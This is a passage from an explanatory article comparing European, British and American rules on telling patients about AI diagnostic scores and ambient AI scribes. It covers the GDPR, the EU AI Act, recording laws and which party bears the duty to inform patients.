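European patients can find out more by asking, and Gail Raphael would have had a much better case there. In a 2023 case against Austria's postal service, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people who ask who received their data are normally entitled to the recipients' names, not just the categories of recipient. The organisation can give only categories if it can't identify the recipients or if the request is plainly unfounded or excessive. The ruling turns what Hatherley calls a reactive duty into law, and it entitles patients to information that an American clinic may leave off its list of disclosures. Patients can also request a copy of their personal data, including any recording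 of their voice that the hospital or its contractor still has, subject to the rights of other people on the recording.

Under the GDPR, a hospital that wants to use data for a new purpose must tell patients first. A scribe company that becomes a controller by using identifiable recordings for its own product generally has to inform the patients itself. There are exceptions, for instance where informing people would take disproportionate effort, and a company with no contact details for patients would surely claim this exception. Anonymising the recordings before reuse also needs a legal basis, because it is itself a use of personal data.

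The GDPR also requires an organisation to disclose when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, and to explain the logic involved. This rule does not apply to a hospital if a doctor weighs an HIV score and decides for herself. But in another 2023 case, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a clinic might owe patients an explanation if its doctors nearly always followed the software's suggestions.

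The EU's AI Act adds duties that depend on the technology. Since August 2026, developers of systems that interact directly with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This covers a chatbot that questions patients but probably not an AI scribe.

The EU AI Act will require hospitals to tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make or assist decisions about them. In medicine, this mainly means software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest. It doesn't cover most diagnostic software, which counts as high-risk under a different part of the Act that deals with products such as medical devices. A European hospital might therefore have to tell a patient that AI had helped decide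 how long he waited in the emergency department, but the Act wouldn't require it to tell him that AI had read his scan.

In Britain, doctors also have a duty of confidentiality under common law. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, lets them rely on a patient's implied consent to share information for direct care only if information about this sharing is readily available to patients, the patient hasn't objected, and the recipient understands that the information is confidential. Writing a note fits these conditions fairly well if patients can easily learn about the scribe. Training a product doesn't fit, because it isn't direct care. The Royal Free wrongly relied on implied consent for a similar purpose, testing an app.

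Under NHS England's guidance on ambient scribes, published in April 2025, an organisation that adopts one of these tools has to assess the data protection risks before using it, and may be liable for harm even though it bought the software from someone else. The organisation should also be open with patients about how the tool handles their data.

### What sets off each rule

The same two tools, the HIV score and the scribe, produce different duties under these laws.

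| Rule | What triggers it | HIV score | Scribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA's privacy notice | Use of patient data | General notice only | General notice only |
| All-party recording laws | Recording a private conversation | No duty | Tell or ask everyone present |
| California's AB 3030 | AI-written messages about health | No duty | No duty |
| Texas's SB 1188 | AI in diagnosis or treatment | Probably tell | Probably no duty |
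| Illinois's therapy law | AI in a recorded therapy session | No duty | Ask in writing |
| GDPR | Use of personal data | Explain the purpose | Explain purpose, recipients and storage |
| EU AI Act | Chatbots, emergency triage and some other AI | Probably no duty | Probably no duty |

Laws that apply when AI is used mostly protect patients from being misled about who is talking to them or what influenced their treatment. They would not have required anyone to inform the patients in the Royal Free case, because that app didn't use machine learning. Laws that apply when patient data is shared cover any company that receives it, but in the United States they don't require hospitals to describe the sharing in terms that would help patients make decisions about it.

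Where American law requires patients to be told about an AI scribe, it does so mostly through recording laws, which weren't designed for that purpose. They apply because the scribe uses a microphone, and wouldn't apply if a doctor typed what the patient said into a company's software.

### Who has to tell

Most of these duties fall on the clinic or hospital, which writes the HIPAA notice, adds California's disclaimers and informs patients under the GDPR. Texas's SB 1188 and the Illinois therapy law put the duty on the individual practitioner instead. In the United States, the companies that make AI rarely have to tell patients anything. Gerke and Simon describe a federal rule that requires developers of certain predictive tools in record systems to be transparent about them, but it typically doesn't extend to doctors, so the information can stop at the hospital's purchasing office.

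Contracts shift more of the duty to the clinician. Abridge's terms make the clinician solely responsible for getting consent. The Californian patients seem to have reasoned similarly, since their complaint names Sutter and MemorialCare as defendants but not Abridge. It is sensible to hold the hospital responsible, because it chose the company and signed the contract, but less sensible to leave consent to a doctor who never saw that contract.

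But the doctor has to do some of the telling, because she knows when the recording starts, who else is in the room and whether the patient seems uneasy, and she can switch the scribe off. UC San Diego Health told Sisson that it gets written consent once a year and also asks the patient and everyone else in the room at each visit. Kaiser said that its care teams ask patients and anyone with them for permission. Scripps Health, another large San Diego provider, declined to say whether it uses such a system. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group in Washington, D.C., told Sisson that consent should be separate from other paperwork and that patients should be able to withdraw it.

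The hospital's role is to find out the facts and make them available to patients and doctors. *AI scribes and BC privacy law*, from British Columbia's privacy regulator (OIPC BC), offers a fairly complete model. Organisations there need a patient's express consent, spoken or written, before they first use a scribe, and patients can withdraw it without any change to their care. The organisation remains responsible for what happens to the information. It must also delete the voice recording after transcription, which helps even patients who never read a notice.

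Hospitals also have to avoid making promises that no hospital can keep, such as UCSF Health's statement to patients on its website that "your privacy is always protected."

The facts still have to come from the company. If its explanations are as unclear as Microsoft's answers to nurses about stored audio, a nurse may mislead her patients in good faith. Under most of these laws, any claim the patients had would be against her hospital.
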